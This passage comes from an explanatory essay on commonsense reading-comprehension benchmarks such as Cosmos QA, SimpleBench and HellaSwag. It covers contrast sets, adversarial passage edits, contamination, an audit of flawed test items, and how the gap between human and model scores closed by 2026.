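Nobody would write a shuffled passage. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed a more natural alteration, in which experts on a dataset edit a test item slightly by hand so that the right answer changes. The original item's accidental cues mostly survive the edit, so a model that relies on them will give the old answer. The experts don't consult a model while editing, which avoids the selection effects of adversarial filtering.

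One of their items comes from MC-TACO, a test of common sense about time. In the passage, a woman meets a former lover, Tom, who is now an alcoholic. The reader has to judge whether "every other night" is a likely answer to how often Tom drinks, and it is. In the edited version, Tom has very healthy habits, so the same answer becomes unlikely. Under a strict scoring rule, RoBERTa scored 38.0% on the original MC-TACO items and 14.0% on the edited ones.

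Edited items could be harder for people as well as machines, so Gardner and colleagues took the test themselves for four of their ten datasets. No one answered items they had personally edited.

| Test | Model, original | Model, edited | People, original | People, edited | Gap, original | Gap, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 93.8 | 84.2 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 0.5 | 9.7 |
| Perspectrum | 90.3 | 85.7 | 91.5 | 90.3 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
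| Quoref | 70.5 | 55.4 | 95.2 | 88.4 | 24.7 | 33.0 |
| ROPES | 47.7 | 32.5 | 76.0 | 73.0 | 28.3 | 40.5 |

(IMDb asks whether a film review is positive, and Perspectrum whether a statement supports a claim. Quoref questions depend on who or what a word refers to, and ROPES questions apply causes and effects from a passage to a new situation.)

The gap grew on all four tests, by 3 to 12 points. This is some of the best evidence that the usual test scores hide a difference in ability, because the items are natural and people took both versions. The model's drop can be misleading on its own. On Quoref the model lost 15.1 points, but people also lost 6.8, so the edited items were harder in general. The human scores come from only about 100 items per test, so the smaller differences could be noise. The people were also researchers in the field, who may read more carefully than crowdworkers.

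Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets can reveal a model's weakness but cannot prove that it has the ability being tested. For example, in one IMDb item, the editors turned a bad review into a good one partly by changing "fails miserably" to "creates a deep connection". A program that counts positive and negative words would get both versions right.

Contrast sets take little time to make. For most of the datasets, an edit took between one and three minutes, so 1,000 edited items would take about 17 to 50 hours. At that rate, one person could write a contrast set for Cosmos QA in about a week.

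*Locke's Holiday* (Søgaard, 2021) tests models on passages that contradict common knowledge. One of them reads "Washington is a number. Boston is a city." When asked what Washington is, the models answered "a city". Søgaard wrote 20 such items and gave each to three crowdworkers, whose 60 answers were all correct. He published the answers of two of the models, and each got 2 of the 20 right.

These models had the common knowledge that Washington is a city but failed to set it aside when the passage contradicted it. Readers of Cosmos QA also have to set common sense aside whenever a blogger does something unusual. But Søgaard wrote the 20 items to demonstrate this failure, so they can't show how common it is.

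Søgaard also generated 11,699 more items by putting random nouns into the same sentence patterns, and four models answered between 10% and 30% of them exactly right. In one, a she-oak likes compositae and dyspnea is the best friend of a goosefoot. No people took this larger test. They would probably do well on "Ranch is a lobe", but it's less clear how they would do on the goosefoot passage. He also suggests that more advanced models are more prone to this failure, because an older model had the most exact matches. But a newer model based on RoBERTa came first on a second measure, which gives credit for partly correct answers.

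### GPT-4 and later models

The models in these experiments date from 2020 or earlier, and all learned from thousands of labelled examples. *Guiding LLM to Fool Itself* (Levy, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2023) tested whether large language models have the same weakness. It used GPT-4 to edit passages from SQuAD and NewsQA, a reading test based on news articles, to mislead an older model, GPT-3.5.

GPT-4 added a sentence that answers a similar but different question. It also moved words from the question further from the right answer, and rewrote the text around the answer to share fewer words with the question. At most steps it produced several versions, and the researchers kept the one that misled GPT-3.5 most. They then checked by hand that the original answer was still correct. About 18% of the edits failed this check, so without human checking, a test like this would have had many wrong answers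 in its answer key.

On the 247 remaining SQuAD items, the share of GPT-3.5's answers that contained the right phrase fell from 83.4% to 42.9%. Much of this drop follows from the method, since the researchers chose the edits for their effect on GPT-3.5. GPT-4's answers were not used to choose the edits, but its score still fell from 95.6% to 75.7%.

As a control, Levy and colleagues also had GPT-4 extend the passages and rephrase the sentence containing the answer without adding anything misleading. These harmless edits lowered GPT-4's score by 10 points, so the misleading content accounted for only about half of its 20-point drop.

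So the weakness that Si and colleagues found in 2019 was still present in 2023, though GPT-4 seems to have had a milder form of it. The two experiments are hard to compare directly because the GPT-4 experiment used fluent, well-aimed distractions, which are presumably harder to ignore than gibberish, and because SQuAD's questions are about facts stated in the text rather than common sense. Levy and colleagues also did not measure how well people do on the edited passages.

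GPT-4 is also more than three years old, and its results do not carry over to models from late 2026. BrainBench's brainteasers suggest that familiar-looking questions can still mislead recent models. But these are new puzzles rather than altered versions of items the models get right, so they can't show whether a model fails because it relies on cues or because the puzzle is hard.

### Failing a test and lacking an ability

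There is strong evidence that the models of 2019 lacked reasoning. They did things that a reader who had pictured the situation in the passage would not do. BERT chose meaningless strings over sensible answers and got many questions right even when the passage was in random order. RoBERTa often failed to change its answer when a fact changed.

These models might still have been able to reason to some extent. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies a distinction from linguistics and psychology to such cases. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when tested. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a slip but still knows the past tense of "swim".

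When psychologists show babies a puppet show in which an object floats in mid-air, they stare at it for longer, which suggests that they expected it to fall. They drop their favourite toys as if they knew nothing about gravity because they have poor control of their hands. Chimpanzees' difficulty with language, however, turned out to be real. They don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised one with sign language instead. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar.

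Firestone advises removing such obstacles before drawing conclusions about competence. One obstacle for BERT is that every option in its fine-tuning items made some sense, so it never learned that an option might be gibberish, and matching words was a reasonable way to choose. A fair test would include some gibberish in the training items and see whether BERT learns to ignore it. Liu and colleagues did something close to this with an older model, and 100 examples were enough to undo most of the harm from irrelevant words. By that standard, the 36.2% on MCScript may reflect what BERT's training left out more than a lack of competence.

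There is also direct evidence that a model can use cues and still reason. In Srikanth and Rudinger's experiment, RoBERTa gave the new correct answer for about three quarters of the edited sentence pairs, even though the old cues remained.

The distinction has limits as a defence of language models, because one can call almost any of their failures a problem of performance, whereas psychologists had an independent reason to suspect clumsy hands in babies. Ignoring irrelevant words is also arguably part of reading. Someone who changes their mind about when the narrator woke up because of a meaningless string at the end of the page has not understood the story very well, whatever else they know.

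Human scores need the same care. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns of "anthropofabulation", the habit of scoring other minds against an inflated idea of human ability. Si and colleagues assumed that people would ignore the gibberish but did not test anyone. That assumption is safe when the gibberish is one of the options, but less safe when it is a string at the end of a passage read by hurried crowdworkers. If people kept their 98.2% on MCScript, the gap would have grown from 10.5 points to 62, but the 62 is a guess until people are tested on the altered items.

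Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, objects that researchers often cite failures like these from old models as if they applied to current ones. His main example is a 2017 experiment in which Jia and Liang added misleading sentences to SQuAD passages. The best system they tested fell from 81 to 39. In later tests on the same altered passages, a small BERT scored 64 and XLNet (2019) scored 69. The weakness remained, but the error rate on these passages had halved in two years, while papers kept citing the original result as a fact about neural networks.

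Bowman proposes that anyone who reports a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether someone designed the test to trick it or a similar model. By that standard, a report of Si and colleagues' result should now say that the model was a BERT from 2019, that it is far weaker than current models, and that the researchers designed the alterations to fool it. However, they did not build the test from items that BERT got wrong, which would have guaranteed a low score.

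Published analyses can lag well behind the newest models. In a sample of ten papers from a 2021 conference that analysed pretrained models, Bowman found that none studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT. On the Winograd puzzles in SuperGLUE, BERT scored slightly below chance with the small training set provided, while DeBERTa, which was already available, scored 96%.

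## How the gap closed and where it stands in 2026

Most of the Cosmos QA gap disappeared within about two years. On the unfiltered development items that Phang and colleagues used, BERT-large scored 61.9% and the best of their 18 models, a DeBERTa, scored 87.6%. Cosmos QA's public leaderboard scored submissions on the 7,000 test items, whose answers were secret. UNICORN, a 2021 model trained on six commonsense tests, reached 91.8% there.

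| Model | Items | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model of the 2019 paper | Test | 68.4 | 25.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | Development | 78.5 | 15.5 |
| ELECTRA-large | Development | 83.2 | 10.8 |
| Best DeBERTa | Development | 87.6 | 6.4 |
| UNICORN | Test | 91.8 | 2.2 |

The last gap is smaller than the margin of error on the human score, so UNICORN may have matched the panel of three crowdworkers. It probably matched a single worker, if voting raises scores as little on Cosmos QA as it did on SWAG.

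Different teams get different scores from the same model, so the steps in between are approximate, and comparisons within one team's results are safer. BERT-large scored 67.1% for Huang and colleagues and 61.9% for Phang and colleagues. RoBERTa-large scored 78.5% for Phang and colleagues but 83.5% in the list that Lourie and colleagues published.

### More pretraining or a commonsense module

RoBERTa is nearly the same network as BERT, but its makers trained it for longer on about ten times as much text. In Phang and colleagues' results, the extra training alone raised the large version's score on Cosmos QA by 16.6 points, almost two thirds of the gap between BERT-large and the best DeBERTa. Among smaller models, RoBERTa-base scored 67.1%, while a network of the same size pretrained on only a billion words scored 55.0%.

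None of these models had a component for common sense. Other researchers did build one. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Commonsense Evidence Generation and Injection in Reading Comprehension*, describe a system called CEGI that gives RoBERTa extra information about each item. In one passage, an old man lies bleeding on the pavement while a young man nearby dials his phone. The question is what may happen after the call, and the right option is that an ambulance would likely come. CEGI handles such an item in four steps:

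1. A language model reads the passage and question and writes a sentence about what probably happens, in this case "He will call for medical attention."
2. A second component looks for related facts in an extended version of ConceptNet, such as that ambulances are found at hospitals.
3. RoBERTa reads the passage, the question, one option and this extra evidence together, and does the same for each of the other options.
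4. A further network compares the four options with each other and picks one.

CEGI scored 83.6% on the leaderboard, a record at the time. It is hard to tell from that score whether the evidence helped much, because CEGI beat the plain RoBERTa-large that scored 83.5% by only 0.1 points but the one that scored 78.5% by about five. CEGI's first component was also trained on Cosmos QA's right answers, partly by learning to tell them from the distractors, so it could have learned the writers' habits along with some common sense. DeBERTa soon scored higher without any of these components.

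UNICORN had no such module either, though it trained on five other commonsense tests. That extra training raised the score of the smaller T5-large by only 1.3 points. UNICORN uses the largest T5, which has about 14 times as many adjustable numbers, and its size probably accounts for most of the remaining difference.

Huang and colleagues had presented the gap as a reason for more research on commonsense reasoning in context. But the 18 models rank in almost the same order on Cosmos QA as on MNLI, where models judge whether one sentence follows from another. No model moves by more than two places, and the rank correlation is 0.97 (1 would be an identical order). If Cosmos QA had measured a separate ability that language models lacked, we would expect some models to do well on other language tasks and still do badly on it, but none of the 18 did.

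The 2019 diagnosis that BERT lacked common sense may still have been right. Ordinary text is full of information about how people behave, and a model trained on ten times as much of it may learn more of that information, along with everything else. MNLI also requires some everyday knowledge. But the diagnosis was less useful for choosing a remedy, since general pretraining closed most of the gap and the contribution of special modules is hard to detect.

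### The options-only score also rose

Some of the progress may have come from models getting better at using cues in the answer options. Between the BERT of 2019 and the DeBERTa that Ashida and Sugawara tested in 2022, the score on complete items rose by about 21 points, from 67.1% to 87.8%. The score with only the options shown rose by about 17 points, from 40.3% to 57.2%. The second rise is about four fifths the size of the first, but this doesn't establish that four fifths of the progress came from better use of those cues.

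The subtraction doesn't support that, because the two increases may concern different items. BERT already got 67.1% of the items right with the full input, and the 57.2% that DeBERTa can answer from the options alone could all be among them. In that case, DeBERTa could answer none of its newly solved items from the options alone, and cues would have contributed nothing to the rise. At the other extreme, every newly solved item might have a cue. The published totals are compatible with either extreme, so settling this would take both models' answers to each item.

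Better pretraining may also have caused both increases, since it helps a model notice that an option is silly and work out what happened in a blog post. The two scores would then rise together even if the model did not need the cues once it had the passage.

The best evidence against the cue explanation comes from models that never trained on Cosmos QA and so could not have learned its writers' habits. After training only on the English exams in RACE, BERT scored 42.5% on Cosmos QA and DeBERTa scored 66.8%. This 24-point rise is slightly larger than the rise among models that did train on Cosmos QA. Habits specific to the dataset cannot explain it, though general skill at spotting bad distractors might explain some of it.

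### Large language models with a few examples

Some later models scored higher without being fine-tuned on Cosmos QA for the test. In *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested open models on 5,000 multiple-choice questions, with five worked examples before each one. Qwen-14B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, got 91.5% right, and a larger Qwen model did better still. Gemma-7B scored 85.3%, Llama-2-7B 65.8% and Falcon-7B 25.0%. These last three are about the same size, so size alone does not determine the score.

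Ye and colleagues made these items harder than the originals in one respect by adding two options to every question, "I don't know" and "None of the above", which lowers the chance score from 25% to 17%. About 72% of Cosmos QA items already include "None of the above". Unless the researchers removed the duplicates, about 7% of the items had two identical right answers, only one of which counted as correct. A perfect reader who chose between them at random would lose about three points.

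Krause and Stolzenburg (2024), in *From Data to Commonsense Reasoning*, gave three models 30 random items from each of 11 tests. On Cosmos QA, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters got all 30 right, GPT-3.5 got 23 and a small Gemma model got 20. A perfect score on 30 items is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 88%, so it doesn't establish that Llama 3 is better than people. Some of the other two models' difficulties were with the language of blogs, including abbreviations such as "subs" for subscribers and "yrs" for years, rather than with how people behave.

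The same study reports that Llama 3 beat people on all ten tests where it compared them, with accuracy 21% higher on average. The people were volunteers who filled in an online questionnaire with two questions from each test. The human score for any one test therefore depends mostly on which two questions were drawn, and is not comparable to the 94.0% from 2019.

### Contamination

Ye and colleagues took their items from the training and development sets because the answers to the test set are not public. These items and their answers have been on the internet since 2019, and large language models train on much of the internet, so a model's training data may include them. This problem, called contamination, did not affect BERT's score. Developers may also have included the items deliberately, since Cosmos QA's training items exist for models to train on.

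A contaminated model can remember an answer instead of working it out. Suppose it remembers a share $k$ of the items and answers the others with accuracy $a$. Its score is

$$s = k + (1-k)\,a, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a = \frac{s-k}{1-k}.$$

Qwen-14B's score of 91.5% is 2.5 points below the human score. If the model had memorized 30% of the items, its accuracy on the rest would be about 88%, and the gap on those items would be about 6 points. If it had memorized half, the gap would be 11 points. The 30% and 50% figures are hypothetical, because nobody outside the company knows what data Qwen was trained on.

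Contamination therefore makes a closed gap less convincing and a remaining gap more convincing, since the model still scored below people even though it may have seen the answers. The people tested presumably had not seen them, so only the machine score needs this correction.

Exposure to the test answers during training cannot explain how the gap first closed. The text that RoBERTa and T5 learned from predates September 2019, when Cosmos QA came out, and UNICORN's 91.8% is a leaderboard score on secret answers. The Allen Institute for AI, which ran the leaderboard, announced that it would archive its leaderboards in mid-May 2025 and accept no more submissions, though it still planned to show past results. A new model's score on Cosmos QA will therefore normally come from items with public answers.

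### An audit of twelve tests

Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, checked how common contamination and other flaws are in multiple-choice tests. (Balepur also led the 2025 study of how models choose an answer without the question.) They took up to 1,000 items from each of 12 tests, including CommonsenseQA, Social IQa, PIQA, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Cosmos QA was not one of the 12. Language models judged each item in three ways:

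- **Contamination.** A program searches Google for the question and its right answer, and GPT-5 judges whether the item appears on one of the pages found. A page that merely contains the relevant fact does not count.
- **Shortcuts.** GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet try to pick the answer from the options alone and to guess the question. The item has a shortcut if the models choose the right option but the guessed question means something different from the real one.
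- **Writing errors.** Models check the item against 19 rules from a rubric for university exams. Among other things, the question should be clear, exactly one answer should be right, the distractors should be plausible, and "none of the above" should not be an option. (Most of Cosmos QA would break that last rule.)

Balepur and colleagues treat an item with two or more writing errors as unacceptable, a standard they take from educational research. By their count, more than 90% of the items in seven of the 12 tests probably fail that standard. Every HellaSwag item they checked fails it, and the average HellaSwag item breaks about eight of the 19 writing rules. Tests made from real student exams had far fewer errors than those written by crowdworkers or programs, but their items turned up online more often, for example on flashcard sites.

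They then gave the items to ten models from 2024 and 2025. The table shows the models' average accuracy on four commonsense tests, next to human scores from other studies.

| Test | Items with two or more errors | Other items | Human score on all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 77 | 89 | 88.9 |
| Social IQa | 79 | 97 | 89.1 |
| PIQA | 90 | 93 | 94.9 |
| HellaSwag | 78 | – | over 95 |

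(The human score for Social IQa comes from the new majority votes that Palta and colleagues collected on 125 items.)

On Social IQa, the models scored 18 points higher on the better-written items. On CommonsenseQA, they scored as high on the better-written items as people did on the whole test in 2019. Poorly written items may therefore account for part of the remaining gaps. This agrees with a study by Palta and colleagues, in which people considered more than a fifth of the items in both tests doubtful.

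The 97% needs some caution, though. The ten models averaged about 80% on all the Social IQa items, so the better-written ones can only be a small part of the sample, perhaps one in twenty. They may also be easier for other reasons. A short question about an obvious situation gives a writer fewer chances to break rules and is also easier to answer. We don't know how people would score on each group of items, but they would presumably also do better on the better-written ones, and the gap might then shrink less than the machine scores suggest.

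Another problem with using models as judges is that the judges came from the same families as some of the models tested. A judge may label an item unclear or badly written because the item is hard for models in its family, which would produce a link between "writing errors" and wrong answers even if the writing were fine.

Balepur and colleagues compared their judges with people by collecting 8,042 human judgements and measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best model reached 0.61 on shortcuts and 0.53 on writing errors, and the best combination of search engine and model reached 0.44 on contamination. These scores show moderate agreement by the usual standards. For writing errors, the best model matched the human label 82% of the time, compared with 74% for simply labelling every item as sound.

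If the judges wrongly reported a violation 5% of the time, independently for each of the 19 rules, a quarter of perfectly written items would be marked with two or more errors. This may explain some of the very high error rates.

#### Shortcuts and online copies

On TruthfulQA, the models could find the right answer to 83% of the items without seeing the question. Balepur and colleagues then excluded the items where the models had also guessed the question, because they considered those effectively answered as intended. That left shortcuts in 6% of TruthfulQA items but 23% of Social IQa items.

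The drop from 83% to 6% is probably too large. As in their earlier study, a model may have made up the question to fit an option it had already chosen. Contamination could also exaggerate the drop. The audit found 47% of TruthfulQA's items online, and a model that recognises a set of options from its training might recall the question that goes with them, which this method would count as legitimate inference. The true share of items with a shortcut probably lies between 6% and 83%, but the audit gives no way to tell where.

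Across the 12 tests, the ten models averaged 78% on items with online copies and 76% on the others. On MMLU, which consists largely of exam questions, they scored ten points higher on items with online copies. On TruthfulQA and CommonsenseQA, they did slightly worse on such items. So there is little sign here that contamination raises scores on commonsense tests.

However, the method probably misses much of the contamination. People judged that 86% of the items it flagged were online, but it overlooked many others. It found almost no contamination in HellaSwag, although anyone has been able to download that test since 2019. Search engines are much better at finding web pages than the contents of data files, and developers may have trained a model on both.

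Removing the items with online copies or shortcuts left the ranking of the ten models unchanged. Removing the badly written items moved some models by up to two places, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first. Its average score rose from 86.5% to 96.1%, but almost half of that rise came from a change in the mix of tests. It scored 90.9% on a random selection of the same size.

#### Repairing a test

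The audit also covers tests that other researchers had tried to repair. In GoldenSwag, the corrected subset of HellaSwag, 4% of items have more than one right answer, compared with 18% in HellaSwag, and the ten models average 84% instead of 78%. But 79% of GoldenSwag's items have options that do not fit the question grammatically, compared with 68% in HellaSwag.

MMLU-Pro, by contrast, was meant to make MMLU harder again. A language model wrote more distractors, and the ten models' average fell from 79% to 63%. In one item, the question is how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The marked answer is "zero", but one of the new distractors is "does not change", so a model that picks it is right but gets no mark. Balepur and colleagues estimate that 22% of MMLU-Pro's items have more than one right answer, compared with 10% in MMLU. Distractors like this can easily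 reopen a gap between human and machine scores without identifying anything the machines can't do.

### SimpleBench

Researchers have also written new commonsense tests since the old ones became too easy. The SimpleBench paper, *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*, presents more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, many of them trick questions. Nine people averaged 83.7%. The best model in the first published results, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored 41.7%. This 42-point gap was much wider than the one on Cosmos QA in 2019.

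| Date | Best model | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | o1-preview | 41.7 | 42.0 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 7.3 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable | 81.9 | 1.8 |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6 | −2.9 |

The first two scores come from SimpleBench itself and the third from Doroshenko, who tracks AI leaderboards in a newsletter. The newest score is in Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a browser company's copy of the leaderboard as of 8 September. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro was just behind that score at 86.5%, and the ordinary GPT-6 Astra was level with people at 83.6%. The introduction on SimpleBench's website predates these results, since it still places people ahead of every model and gives Claude Fable's 81.9% as the highest machine score.

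The best model's 2.9-point lead is too small to show that it is better than people at these questions. The nine participants each answered 25 random questions, giving 225 answers, or about one per question. If all nine were equally good, the margin of error on their 83.7% score would be about 5 points either way. The actual margin is larger because people differ in ability. The participants were also native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics, so they may not be typical of people in general.

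SimpleBench compares models with an average person, whereas Cosmos QA compared them with a vote of three people. If three people, each with 83.7% accuracy, voted and made their mistakes independently, they would score 93%, and the best model would still be 6 points behind. If voting helped as little as it did on SWAG, they would score about 86%, and there would be no gap. It is therefore unclear whether SimpleBench's gap has closed by the standard that produced Cosmos QA's 25.6-point gap.

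According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, the test's questions were meant to challenge the models of the time while being fairly easy for people. Philip of the channel AI Explained, who created the test, advertised an early version as one where people can score above 90% and leading models get less than half. The nine participants later fell short of that 90%. Because the test was partly meant to show a wide gap, the 42-point gap in 2024 is weak evidence of how models did on everyday questions in general. The gap's closing is more informative, since nobody picked the questions to suit the models of 2026.

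Contamination is less of a worry than with Cosmos QA, because Philip keeps most of the questions private. But a few are public, and testing a company's model usually means sending the private ones to the company's servers.

### Gaps that remain

On the older tests, the ten models in the audit by Balepur and colleagues still scored below people on average, by about 4 points on PIQA, 11 on CommonsenseQA and 17 or more on HellaSwag. Some of the ten are weak, averaging as low as 53% across all 12 tests, while GPT-5 averages 88%. The best model's gap is therefore smaller than these figures, and newer models have probably narrowed it further. HellaSwag, which has the widest gap, is also the test whose wrong answers were filtered to fool BERT and whose items all have several writing errors.

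The best model scored 80.3% on BrainBench in March, but the only evidence that people would do better is the authors' opinion that the brainteasers are easy. That opinion may be wrong, since people found SimpleBench harder than its author expected. The model's score is probably out of date as well. On SimpleBench, the record was 79.6% shortly before June and seven points higher by September.

*Humanity's First Exam* measured a human score of 90.8%, but it selected for tasks that most people solve and leading models sometimes fail. As long as leading models make any mistakes that most people don't, someone can collect enough of them to fill a test.
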